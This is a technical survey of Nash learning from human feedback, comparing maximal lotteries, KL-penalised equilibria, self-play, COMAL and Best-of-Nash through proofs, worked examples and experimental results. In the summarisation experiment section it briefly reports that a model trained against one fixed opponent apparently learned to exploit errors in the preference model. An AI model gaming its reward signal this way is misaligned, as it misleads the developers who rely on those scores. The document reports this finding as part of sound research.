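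Munos and colleagues found that self-play did better than training against a fixed opponent in an experiment on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. They first taught a language model to summarise by imitation and used it as the reference policy. They then trained copies of it with several methods, for 10,000 steps each. PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, judged 2,000 samples for each win rate, giving a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

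The exact Nash-MD update requires the win rate of every possible response, which is out of reach for a language model. The practical version samples one response y from the current policy and another, y', from the mixture. It then makes y more or less likely in proportion to

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The reference model's weight in the mixture, β, stays fixed throughout training instead of shrinking. Setting β to 0 gives self-play, and setting it to 1 trains the policy only to beat the starting model. The program also mixes the two models one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which differs from mixing the probabilities of whole responses.

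The convergence proof therefore doesn't cover the experiment. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, note that much of the theory in this area similarly lets the policy be any distribution over responses, when in practice it is a neural network. Even if the proof did apply, its bound after 10,000 steps with the experiment's τ of 0.008 would be 12.5, which would allow the trained policy to have almost nothing in common with the equilibrium.

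| Training method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Mixture, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Mixture, β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Mixture, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Mixture, β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Mixture, β = 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| Mixture, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Starting model as the only opponent (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |
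| RLHF | 99.0% | 50% |

The model trained only to beat the starting model won 14.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF model. Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit the preference model's errors in comparisons with that one opponent.

Nearly all of the better methods beat the starting model more than 96% of the time, so direct comparisons separate them more clearly. The model with β = 0.125 beat RLHF 59.8% of the time and also beat every other model in the experiment, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The win rate against RLHF doesn't change smoothly with β, however. It falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%, which is more variation than sampling error in the judging would normally produce. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of this, and the best of six mixtures is likely to look better than it really is.

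In the experiment, RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat the β = 0.5 mixture 50.1% of the time, and that mixture beat RLHF 50.1% of the time. These results form a cycle, but each is within the margin of error of a tie, so they provide no real evidence of cycles between models.

The win rates depended heavily on the judge. When Munos and colleagues scored the models with the preference model used in training, including the KL penalty, self-play beat RLHF 74.1% of the time and the β = 0.125 mixture beat it 76.9% of the time. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the figures were 48.9% and 59.8%. Some of the difference may come from the penalty, but a policy trained on a preference model also has an advantage when the same model judges it. The equilibrium's guarantee likewise covers only win rates according to the preference model, not according to people.

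Munos and colleagues say they ran the experiment to show that NLHF can work in practice with a language model, and they warn that it does not establish which method is better. RLHF learned from a reward model and the other methods from a preference model, so the quality of those models also affected the results. They add that a proper comparison would need a larger and more intensive evaluation.

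## How the Nash policy and the maximal lottery compare

The Nash policy comes from game theory and the maximal lottery from voting theory, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that they are the same for a single prompt with finitely many possible responses and no KL penalty. A model trained by NLHF would therefore have the lottery's voting properties, so they propose training language models towards maximal lotteries. Several of those properties no longer hold in ordinary training, which uses many prompts and usually a KL penalty.

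### The equivalence theorem

The lottery is defined by margins and the Nash policy by win rates, so the proof only has to connect the two. For a pair of responses, let S(y, y') be the share of judges who strictly prefer y, and E(y, y') the share who are indifferent. Since S(y, y') + S(y', y) + E(y, y') = 1, the margin is

M(y, y') = S(y, y') − S(y', y) = 2[S(y, y') + ½E(y, y')] − 1 = 2P(y ≻ y') − 1,

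provided that a tie counts as half a win. Averaging over draws from two policies gives M(π, π') = 2P(π ≻ π') − 1. The expected margin is therefore at least zero exactly when the win rate is at least 1/2, and a policy is a maximal lottery exactly when no rival beats it more than half the time.

Capping the length of responses makes their number finite, though still enormous. There may be no single response that beats every other, which would be called a Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if no two responses are exactly tied, the equilibrium is a single response only when a Condorcet winner exists. Maura-Rivero and colleagues address the possible lack of a winner with the Smith set, the smallest non-empty group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. For a request to summarise the French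 Revolution, the Smith set might be a collection of good summaries.

A maximal lottery never leaves the Smith set. If a policy sometimes did, a rival could copy it but redraw every response that fell outside the set. The rival would tie on average when the original stayed inside and win on average when it strayed. (If the original never stayed inside, any member of the set would beat it.)

The theorem shows that the Nash policy and the maximal lottery are the same, but it does not show that the arguments for them are equivalent. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) points out that the axioms that single out maximal lotteries among voting rules are logically independent of those that single out Nash equilibrium among solution concepts for games.

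### Ties and indifferent judges

Maura-Rivero and colleagues present counting a tie as half a win as their addition to NLHF, but Munos and colleagues already require P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) to add to 1, which has the same effect if ties are split evenly. The half-win matters even when no judge is indifferent, because every response ties with itself. If ties scored zero in the five-voter table, the policy with the best guaranteed score would give R 60% of the time and B 40%, instead of always giving B.

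Most datasets record only which response a judge picked. The theorem still applies if indifferent judges pick each response half the time. Suppose 32% of judges prefer y, 28% prefer y' and 40% are indifferent. An even split gives y a preference probability of 0.52, but if indifferent judges pick y' six times in ten, it falls to 0.48 and y' wins. Randomising the order of the responses removes a bias towards the first position, but not one towards longer answers. Such biases are a serious concern for questions like those on trust, ethics and safety in Petrova and colleagues' survey, where most verdicts were ties.

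Discarding ties keeps the winner of each pair the same but increases its margin. Suppose that in the three-response cycle 35% of judges prefer A to B, 15% prefer B to A and half are indifferent. Counting ties as half-wins gives P(A ≻ B) = 0.6, and discarding them gives 0.7. As before, increasing A's margin over B reduces A's share of the lottery.

### The colour experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024 that had not been trained to follow instructions. The prompt asked for the model's favourite colour and ended just before the answer. For each test they generated 2,048 comparisons, each time drawing two colours and a voter and recording which colour the voter preferred.

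One copy of the model was trained with a reward model and PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF. Another was trained by self-play, in which the model produced several answers at once and each answer's reward was its average probability of being preferred to the others. Neither method used a KL penalty.

| Voters and options | Reward model and PPO | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Five-voter table | Nearly always R | Nearly always B |
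| Same voters, only R and B | Nearly always B | Nearly always B |
| Symmetric cycle of three colours | Always one colour (G) | About a third each |

These results match the theory. R has the highest Borda score in the five-voter table, and B is the Condorcet winner. In the symmetric cycle, all three Borda scores would tie with unlimited data. The reward model therefore scored one colour highest by chance, and PPO then gave that colour every time.

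The experiment confirms that self-play can find the equilibrium when there is one prompt, three one-word answers and a known table of preferences. Self-play read the vote shares directly from the dataset, while PPO used a learned reward model. Self-play also ran for 30 epochs rather than 4, with extra encouragement to vary its answers. These differences don't explain why PPO chose R in the five-voter table, since the Borda theorem predicts R even with unlimited data. But the extra encouragement weakens the result for the symmetric cycle, because it also pushes the model towards giving each answer a third of the time. An unequal cycle, with an equilibrium such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, would have been a better test.

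### What a KL penalty changes

With a uniform reference policy, the penalised equilibrium satisfies π(y) ∝ exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ). Write r, g and b for the probabilities it gives R, G and B in the five-voter table. The win rates against this policy are

- R: 0.5r + g + 0.4b
- G: 0.5g + 0.4b
- B: 0.6r + 0.6g + 0.5b.

Because r + g + b = 1, B's win rate exceeds R's by 0.1 − 0.5g and G's by 0.1 + 0.5r. Dividing by τ = 0.1 and exponentiating gives

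b/r = exp(1 − 5g) and b/g = exp(1 + 5r).

One can solve these equations by starting with a probability of one third for each, computing the two ratios, rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeating. B's probability goes from 33% to 70%, 68% and 63%, and settles at 64.3%, with 30.6% for R and 5.1% for G. As a check, exp(1 − 5 × 0.051) and 0.643/0.306 are both about 2.1.

| τ | R | G | B | B if G is unavailable |
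|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 36% | 52% |
| 0.43 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 5% | 64% | 73% |
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

R and B are equally likely when g = 1/5, at τ = 0.3/log 2 (about 0.43). For larger τ, R is the most likely answer even though B beats it head to head. As the penalty grows, the equilibrium approaches the IPO policy with the reference as its fixed opponent. Changing τ therefore moves NLHF between the Borda rule and the maximal lottery.

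A lopsided reference has a larger effect. If only R and B are available and the reference gives B 1% of the time, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 gives B only 2.7% of the time. At τ = 0.008, the value in Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment, it gives B over 99.9% of the time, because the penalised game multiplies the reference's ratio of B to R by exp(0.1/0.008), or about 270,000. When texts are long, the reference can cancel even a factor this large. For two 100-token answers, it does so if each token of the preferred one is, on average, about 12% less likely under the reference than each token of the other.

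*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) calls a policy an ε-maximal lottery if its win rate is at least 1/2 − ε against every rival. At τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference, always giving B beats the equilibrium 53.6% of the time, so ε is 0.036. More generally, since the equilibrium π* earns a penalised payoff of at least 1/2,

P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 + τ[KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π' ‖ π_ref)].

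Therefore, no rival that is at least as close to the reference can win more than half the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) obtains a similar guarantee by requiring both players to stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference.

No policy can beat a maximal lottery more than half the time, so the inequality also implies that the penalised equilibrium can't be further from the reference than any maximal lottery is. If there are several maximal lotteries, the equilibrium therefore approaches the one closest to the reference as the penalty weight τ shrinks towards zero. For example, if judges split evenly between two responses, the equilibrium keeps the reference's proportions.

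### Policies that cannot treat each prompt separately

With many prompts, the Nash policy is a maximal lottery for each prompt only if the response distribution for each can be set independently. Gölz and colleagues state this assumption. A neural network doesn't fully satisfy it, because the same parameters produce its answers to every prompt.

As an extreme case, suppose a policy must use the same mixture of three styles, a, b and c, on three equally common prompts. All judges rank the styles a > b > c on the first prompt, b > c > a on the second and c > a > b on the third. In the averaged table, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 2/3, so the equilibrium uses each style a third of the time. On each prompt, the policy therefore uses the style that every judge ranks last a third of the time, even though the judges all agree on the best one. A language model can vary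 its output with the prompt, so it is less constrained than this policy, but nobody knows by how much.

Ma and colleagues found a similar effect when choosing among models. Pooling the comparisons from all prompts made Gemini 2.5 Pro the Condorcet winner on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, and GPT-5 the winner on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The equilibria for individual prompts varied widely, and some of those for LiveCodeBench left out GPT-5.

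A constraint can also keep the Nash policy from choosing a Condorcet winner on a single prompt. In an example from Munos and colleagues, a policy must give y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. Although y₂ beats both other responses head to head, the constrained equilibrium always gives y₃, because any policy that uses y₂ must give the weak y₁ twice as often.

If policies can't randomise, an equilibrium may not exist. In the three-response cycle, a developer who always takes the equilibrium's most likely response gets A every time, and C beats A 70% of the time.

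### Errors in the preference model

The equilibrium depends on the learned table of preferences, which may be wrong. Uniform overconfidence or underconfidence doesn't change the equilibrium when there is a Condorcet winner. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that a game whose payoff is a function of the preference probability always selects the Condorcet winner if and only if the payoff for probabilities below 1/2 is lower than for a tie, and the payoff for probabilities above 1/2 is at least as high as for a tie. When preferences form a cycle, the same distortion can still change the shares in the equilibrium mix.

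Errors that move an estimate across 1/2 are more harmful. Suppose the model estimates P(B ≻ G) in the five-voter table as 0.49 instead of 0.6. B still beats R and R still beats G, but G now narrowly beats B. The equilibrium gives B 82%, G 16% and R 2%, so G is ten times as likely as R, although every voter prefers R to G. This couldn't happen with consistent voters and a correct table, because if everyone prefers R to G and 60% prefer B to R, then at least 60% must prefer B to G. A preference model's estimates don't have to satisfy such constraints.

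Reward models can also violate unanimity by giving the lower score to a response that every judge prefers. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about this failure in reward models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features. The failure can occur because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons. The theorem doesn't cover preference models, but these also share parameters across comparisons.

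A KL penalty limits the effect of small errors in the table. Ma and colleagues show that the regularised equilibrium moves by at most an amount proportional to the error divided by the regularisation strength. For a KL penalty with τ = 0.1, errors of at most two percentage points in every entry can shift at most ten percentage points of probability between responses. At τ = 0.008, the bound is too loose to be useful. With only R and B available, lowering P(B ≻ R) from 0.51 to 0.49 cuts B's share from 100% to zero without a penalty, but only from 52% to 48% at τ = 0.1.

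### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Maura-Rivero and colleagues define independence of irrelevant alternatives as the requirement that a rule's choice between a and b depend only on how individuals rank those two. They conclude from the colour experiment that maximal lottery methods meet this requirement, because adding G to R and B left B with nearly all the probability.

Their own symmetric cycle is a counterexample to that conclusion. When only two of the colours are available, the one the majority prefers gets all the probability. Adding the third back raises the losing colour's share from 0 to 1/3, just as adding C to A and B raised B's share in the three-response cycle. G made no difference in the five-voter table because B beats it. A lottery stays maximal after a new option is added only if that option doesn't beat it on average.

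The property that Brandl and Brandt prove concerns how the group compares two lotteries, not which lottery it chooses. The property holds because M(p, q) depends only on the margins between options in p and options in q.

Even this version fails if the available policies can form any convex set, as Brandl and Brandt note. Suppose the choice is between always giving y, a mixture q that gives x two-thirds of the time and z one-third, and any blend of the two. One voter ranks z, y, x and so prefers y to q by a margin of 1/3. Another ranks y last and prefers q by a margin of 1, so the group prefers q. If the first voter instead ranks y first and the second ranks x, y, z, each still prefers the same policy, but the margins become 1 and 1/3, so the group prefers y. Limits on a policy's KL divergence or its parameters can create sets like this.

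Some earlier work concluded that RLHF satisfies independence, but it used a different definition, R. Duncan Luce's, which requires that adding or removing other options never changes the ratio between two options' probabilities. An RLHF policy satisfies this if its scores stay fixed, because removing a response only rescales the probabilities of the rest. Neither the maximal lottery nor the penalised equilibrium satisfies it. In the penalised equilibrium, adding G lowers the ratio of B's probability to R's from 2.7 to 2.1 at τ = 0.1, and puts R ahead at τ = 1.

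### Which voting axioms survive

The colour experiment tested none of these changes, so the table below is based on proofs and small counterexamples. Independence here is the property Brandl and Brandt define.

| Axiom | KL penalty | Restricted policy class | Errors in the preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner gets all the probability | Fails | Fails | Holds if the winner's estimates all stay above 1/2 |
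| A response that everyone ranks below another gets none | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Population-consistency | Holds | Holds if the class is convex | Not guaranteed |
| Exact copies don't affect other responses | Depends on the reference | Fails | Holds if the model treats copies identically |
| Independence | Holds for a fixed reference | Can fail | Holds if estimates for a pair don't depend on other responses |
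| Anonymity | Holds | Holds | Holds if the data and model weight judges equally |

Unanimity still holds under a KL penalty, but in a weaker form. If every judge has a consistent ranking and prefers R to G, then any judge who prefers G to some third response also prefers R to that response. R therefore has a higher win rate than G against any policy that uses all the responses, and training raises R's probability relative to the reference by more than G's.

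Population-consistency still holds because both equilibrium conditions are linear in the preference table. If π satisfies π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) for two groups of judges, it also does so for the merged group, whose win rates are a weighted average of theirs. The same argument applies to a convex policy class without a penalty. Population-consistency can fail with a learned preference model, because a model trained on the merged data may not predict the average of what models trained on each group predict.

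Whether copying a response changes the equilibrium depends on how the reference treats the copies. If the reference divides the response's probability among them, the equilibrium does too, and the other responses keep their shares. If the reference is uniform and G appears twice in the five-voter table, B's share at τ = 0.1 falls from 64% to 59%. The full composition-consistency axiom fails even when the reference divides the probability. For example, if B has two wordings and every judge prefers the first, then with no other options the first is exp(0.5/τ) times as likely as the second, relative to the reference. When R and G are also available, the two wordings are compared with each other less often, so the first wording's advantage shrinks.

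## Computing the equilibrium in training and at inference

Finding the equilibrium of a three-response table takes a few lines of algebra, but a language model can produce too many responses to compare every pair. Practical methods therefore work from samples. Some adjust the model during training. Others leave the model unchanged and compute an equilibrium over a few dozen candidate answers at inference, when a user sends a prompt.

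### Self-play with a single model

The self-play that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used in their colour experiment rewarded each answer by its average win rate against the model's other answers. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had already proposed this scheme, in which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In its idealised form, one round changes the policy to

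π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(s P(y ≻ π_t)),

where s is the step size. SPPO, a later method for language models, carries out this update by regression. As Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe it, SPPO estimates win rates from a handful of samples and trains the new model so that log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] is close to s[P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2].

Algorithms for two-player games often train two models against each other, which takes twice the memory and tends to be unstable. One model is enough here because the game is symmetric. Suppose two copies start out identical and follow the same update rule, and each copy's reward for a response is that response's win rate against the other copy. Both copies then get the same rewards and make the same update, so they remain identical after every round and the developer only needs to train one.

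Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies approaches the equilibrium. Let R_T be the most that any fixed rival could have gained over T rounds by playing in the policy's place, which game theorists call regret. Each policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so for any rival q,

P(q ≻ π_1) + … + P(q ≻ π_T) ≤ T/2 + R_T.

Dividing by T turns the left side into q's win rate against the average policy, so this win rate is at most 1/2 + R_T/T. With a suitably small step size, R_T grows more slowly than T, so any excess over 1/2 shrinks towards zero.

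The experiments used small simulated problems and control tasks, not language models. With three options and three groups of voters, self-play found the maximal lottery almost exactly for a range of group sizes. A method that repeatedly refitted a reward model typically ended up choosing one option every time. On control tasks where a true score decided every comparison, self-play learned at least as efficiently as reward modelling. When the experimenters reversed some judgments at random, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks, perhaps because fitting a reward model averages out noise.

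### Why the latest policy can circle

The guarantee covers the average policy, but developers deploy a single model, usually the latest. In one of Swamy and colleagues' tests, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a flat surface, and any final position lost to positions a little further round a circle. The equilibrium gives all directions equal probability. During training, the robot's final position kept moving round the circle, so it matched the equilibrium only on average.

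When an equilibrium π* uses every response, plain self-play never gets closer to it. Every response then wins exactly half the time against π*, so π* also wins exactly half the time against every policy. Substituting this into the update gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Σ_y π_t(y) exp(s P(y ≻ π_t)) − s/2.

The right side is never negative, because the average win rate under π_t is 1/2 and the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average exponent. It is zero only at an equilibrium. A smaller step slows the outward drift but doesn't reverse it. Repeated retraining can oscillate for the same reason.

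Voting theory has its own version of this process, which *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) attributes to Brandl and Brandt. It starts with an urn of balls, each labelled with an option. At each step, someone draws two balls, asks a random voter which option is better, relabels the losing ball to match the winner and returns both. Occasionally, they also give a random ball a random label, so that no option disappears for good. Under some technical conditions, the average proportions in the urn approach a maximal lottery, although nobody writes down the table of preferences.

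### Moving the reference policy

Nash-MD adds a KL penalty to make the latest policy converge, but it converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) reaches the unpenalised equilibrium by repeatedly solving the penalised game and making each solution the new reference policy. The penalty still limits how far the policy moves in each round, but no longer keeps it close to the original model.

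Let π_ref be the reference in one round and π the solution. Since π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ), the distance to an unpenalised equilibrium π* satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π) = KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) − [P(π* ≻ π) − 1/2]/τ.

The last two terms can only reduce the distance, because a KL divergence is never negative and π* wins at least half the time against any policy. Plain self-play uses almost the same formula, but with win rates against the old policy instead of the new one. That difference makes the policies spiral outward in self-play and inward in COMAL. But each round of COMAL requires solving a game, which takes many small updates.

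The table below shows the results of both methods on the three-response cycle, starting from a uniform policy, with τ = 0.1 for COMAL and the matching step size s = 10 for self-play. The distance is KL(π* ‖ π).

| Round | Self-play: A, B, C | Distance | COMAL: A, B, C | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.087 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.087 |
| 1 | 21%, 58%, 21% | 0.207 | 37%, 44%, 20% | 0.038 |
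| 2 | 21%, 74%, 5% | 0.376 | 44%, 43%, 13% | 0.020 |
| 3 | 36%, 63%, 1% | 0.474 | 51%, 37%, 12% | 0.010 |

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on a cycle with preference probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Only COMAL reached the equilibrium. Repeated DPO, repeated IPO and SPPO circled away from it, and INPO, which solves the penalised game with a fixed reference, converged to a different point.

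They also prove that COMAL's latest policy converges to an exact equilibrium for any τ, even if each round solves its game only approximately, provided the errors shrink fast enough. The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. This assumption is demanding for a language model, though Liu and colleagues call it mild. A language model gives some probability to almost any string of words, so the equilibrium would have to give positive probability to nonsense too.

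The assumption fails in the five-voter table, where the equilibrium gives B all the probability. COMAL still converges there, because the distance formula doesn't need the assumption. At τ = 0.1, the formula implies that the logarithm of B's probability rises in each round by at least the combined probability the new policy gives R and G, so their combined probability must shrink to zero.

### What COMAL's language-model results show

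For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for 18 iterations, updating the reference policy every six. The judge's preference probability P(y ≻ y') was the average of the Bradley-Terry probabilities from two reward models, r₁ and r₂. The same judge then compared the finished models on AlpacaEval's instructions. COMAL won at least 60% of its comparisons with each rival method on Llama and at least 56% on Qwen.

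This judge can't produce a cycle between responses. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between two responses' scores under the two reward models. Then σ(d₁) + σ(d₂) > 1 exactly when d₁ + d₂ > 0, so the mixture always prefers the response with the higher total score, r₁ + r₂. Uneven mixtures can produce cycles, as in Liu and colleagues' example with weights of 60% and 40%, but they trained with equal weights. Without a penalty, the equilibrium for each prompt is the response with the highest total score, which ordinary RLHF could also aim for by using r₁ + r₂ as its reward. The experiment is evidence that moving the reference helps optimisation, but not that it helps with cyclic preferences.

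Part of COMAL's lead on Llama may also come from its penalty schedule. Repeated IPO and INPO deteriorated after six iterations with a light penalty, so Liu and colleagues compared COMAL with the best earlier version of each. COMAL switched to a heavier penalty after six iterations and kept improving. On Qwen, all the methods used the same penalty setting throughout, and COMAL's lead over repeated IPO and INPO was smaller.

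A further experiment, with Qwen2 1.5B, used a judge that takes both responses as input together, so it could in principle produce cyclic preferences. COMAL beat the best version of repeated IPO 56% of the time and nearly tied with the best version of INPO, winning 51% of the time.

### Preference models built to represent cycles

An equilibrium method can respond to a cycle only if its preference model can represent one. Models that read two responses together can, but they need a separate pass for every pair. The General Preference Model avoids this by reading each response once and turning it into a vector v(y). The log-odds that y beats y' are then

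v(y)ᵀ W v(y'),

where W is a fixed matrix that makes the result change sign when the responses swap places.

In two dimensions, each response is like an arrow on a clock face that beats any arrow less than half a turn clockwise from it. Arrows at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock then form a cycle, but no fourth arrow can beat all three, because they don't fit within one half-turn. The two-dimensional model therefore can't represent a Condorcet winner that beats all three responses in a cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that adding dimensions makes such a winner representable in some cases, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle for which it isn't.

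They fix this by adding an ordinary score, so that the log-odds become r(y) − r(y') + v(y)ᵀ W v(y'). The vectors have a fixed length, which limits the cyclic part, so a response with a high enough score beats all the others. On RewardBench 2, a test of picking the best of four responses, this hybrid was right 57.6% of the time with a 2-billion-parameter model and 71.0% with an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 55.9% and 70.1% for Bradley-Terry models of the same sizes. A more flexible model can do better for other reasons, so these small gains don't show that human preferences are cyclic.

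### Best-of-Nash

Training requires access to a model's parameters, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide. A common alternative is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, replace the reward with an equilibrium. Their method, Best-of-Nash, has four steps:

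1. Draw N responses to the prompt from the base model.
2. Ask a preference model to compare every pair, and enter the results in an N × N table.
3. Solve the linear program for the maximal lottery of that table.
4. Draw the answer from the resulting lottery.

Exact copies of a response don't affect the other options in a maximal lottery, so how often the base model produced each response doesn't matter, as long as each appears at least once. These frequencies can change which response is selected by Borda score, because the sampled responses serve as the opponent.

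Solving the linear program is slow when N is large, so Hosseini and colleagues also propose Nash Mirror Descent, which runs a stabilised form of self-play on the table of pairwise preferences and averages the resulting policies. Averaging is practical here because each policy is only a list of N probabilities, whereas averaging large networks is impractical. Most of the computation in both methods goes into the comparisons, of which there are 2,016 for 64 responses and 8,128 for 128.

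### How close Best-of-Nash gets

A policy's duality gap is twice its strongest opponent's win rate, minus 1. Some papers compute the gap from a different payoff. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which applies Nash self-play to image generators, includes the KL penalties in the payoff. At τ = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium of the three-response cycle has a gap of zero with the penalties and 0.04 without them.

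Hosseini and colleagues prove that Best-of-Nash satisfies

gap ≤ 3 ε(x) C_uni(x), provided that N ≥ 4 log(2/ε(x)) C_uni(x).

Here ε(x) is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses that the base model writes to prompt x. The other factor, the universal coverage, is

C_uni(x) = max_π E[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)],

where π_ref is the base model and the average is over responses drawn from π. The maximum belongs to a policy that always gives the base model's least likely response, so C_uni(x) is 1 divided by that response's probability.

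The proof adds up two sources of error. According to the preference model, no mixture of the sampled responses beats the lottery. But the model may be wrong about responses that the base model rarely produces, because they contribute little to ε(x). This error can raise a rival's win rate by up to ε(x)C_uni(x). The strongest response might also be missing from the sample, which adds at most ½ε(x)²C_uni(x) if N meets the condition. Doubling the sum gives a gap of no more than 3ε(x)C_uni(x).

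No method that relies on the same imperfect preference model can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the base model gives K responses equally often, so that C_uni(x) = K. According to the preference model, y₁ beats every other response with probability 1/2 + δ, and all other pairs tie. In one possible world, y₁ actually beats y₂ with probability 1/2 + 3δ. In another, y₂ beats y₁ with probability 1/2 + δ. The preference model is equally wrong in both worlds, so nothing in its output tells them apart. A policy that gives y₁ with probability p has a gap of at least 2(1 − p)δ in one world and 2pδ in the other. The best compromise is p = 1/2, which leaves a gap of at least

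δ = ε(x) C_uni(x)/(2√2).

The two bounds match up to a constant factor of about 8.5. With three equally likely responses and an error of 0.05, the upper bound is 0.45. If the least likely response instead has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound is 150, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. Language models can produce far rarer responses, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for open-ended text, though it does show how errors and rare responses combine.

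### The HelpSteer2 test and the Borda comparison

Hosseini and colleagues tested Best-of-Nash on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness. They trained a reward model and a preference model from the same language model on the same comparisons, and sampled 128 responses to each prompt. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash then compared each selected response with the dataset's human-preferred response. A random response won 47.0% of the time, the response with the highest reward 64.0%, and the Best-of-Nash response 68.0%.

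Best-of-Nash leads reward-based selection by 4.0 percentage points, or about 6% in relative terms. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Even a real lead might come from the preference model rather than the equilibrium. Another test, with 64 candidates, isolates the equilibrium's effect by using the same preference model for both Best-of-Nash and selection by Borda score.

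| Dataset | Random candidate | Highest Borda score | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from comparing candidates with a good preference model rather than from computing an equilibrium. The reason, according to Hosseini and colleagues, is that in 73.8% of the samples they examined, the response with the highest Borda score was also a Condorcet winner, so the Borda rule and the equilibrium chose the same response. At most 26.2% of the samples lacked a Condorcet winner, and the true share may be lower because the Borda rule can miss one. Some of the cycles in those samples may also be errors by the preference model, because 64 answers from one language model are likely to include many close comparisons.

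Hosseini and colleagues argue that this agreement reflects the data and doesn't make the equilibrium redundant, because the Borda rule has no guarantee when there is no Condorcet winner. That is true, but on data like these a developer loses little by using the Borda rule. It can also require fewer comparisons, since a candidate's score can be estimated by comparing it with a random subset of the others.

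Selection at inference also did better than training in one small comparison. With Qwen3 0.6B as the base model, a model trained with Nash-MD won 41.5% of its comparisons with the reference answers, and Best-of-Nash with 64 candidates won 50.5%. But Best-of-Nash needs 64 responses and 2,016 comparisons for every prompt, while the trained model writes one response. Best-of-Nash also can't return an answer that the base model never produces.

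### Testing against the strongest opponent

Hosseini and colleagues use fixed reference answers in all their tests. Huang and colleagues likewise evaluate their trained policies on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, which compare every model with one baseline. These tests measure the win rate against a fixed opponent, which an equilibrium policy isn't chosen to maximise. In the three-response cycle, with A as the only baseline, a policy that always gives C would score 70% and the equilibrium 50%, but the test wouldn't measure how badly C does against B.

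Liu and colleagues' results for Llama show how much the choice of test matters. The table below gives each method's win rate against the starting model and the highest win rate that any other model in the experiment achieved against that method.

| Method | Win rate against the starting model | Strongest rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 93% | 79% |
| DPO | 92% | 79% |
| Repeated IPO | 94% | 60% |
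| INPO | 93% | 64% |
| COMAL | 90% | 40% |

COMAL comes last of the five by the usual measure, but it beats each of the others head to head. Its advantage is less clear with an outside judge. GPT-4 compared each model with a fixed baseline on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Among the Llama models, COMAL scored highest on AlpacaEval but lower than repeated IPO on Arena-Hard. Among the Qwen models, it scored lower than repeated IPO on both. These tests changed both the judge and the opponent, so they can't isolate the effect of either change.

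A better test would try to find each policy's strongest opponent. The evaluator could train a new model solely to beat the finished policy and report its win rate on fresh prompts. This gives a lower bound on the duality gap, since a better-trained opponent might win more often. For Best-of-Nash, the evaluator could draw a large new set of responses and look for the one that does best against the lottery. Measuring that response's win rate needs a second set of judgments, because the best of many noisy estimates is usually too high. The judges should be people, or at least a model that played no part in training or selection. Reporting results separately for prompts with and without a Condorcet winner would show whether any improvement comes from handling cycles.

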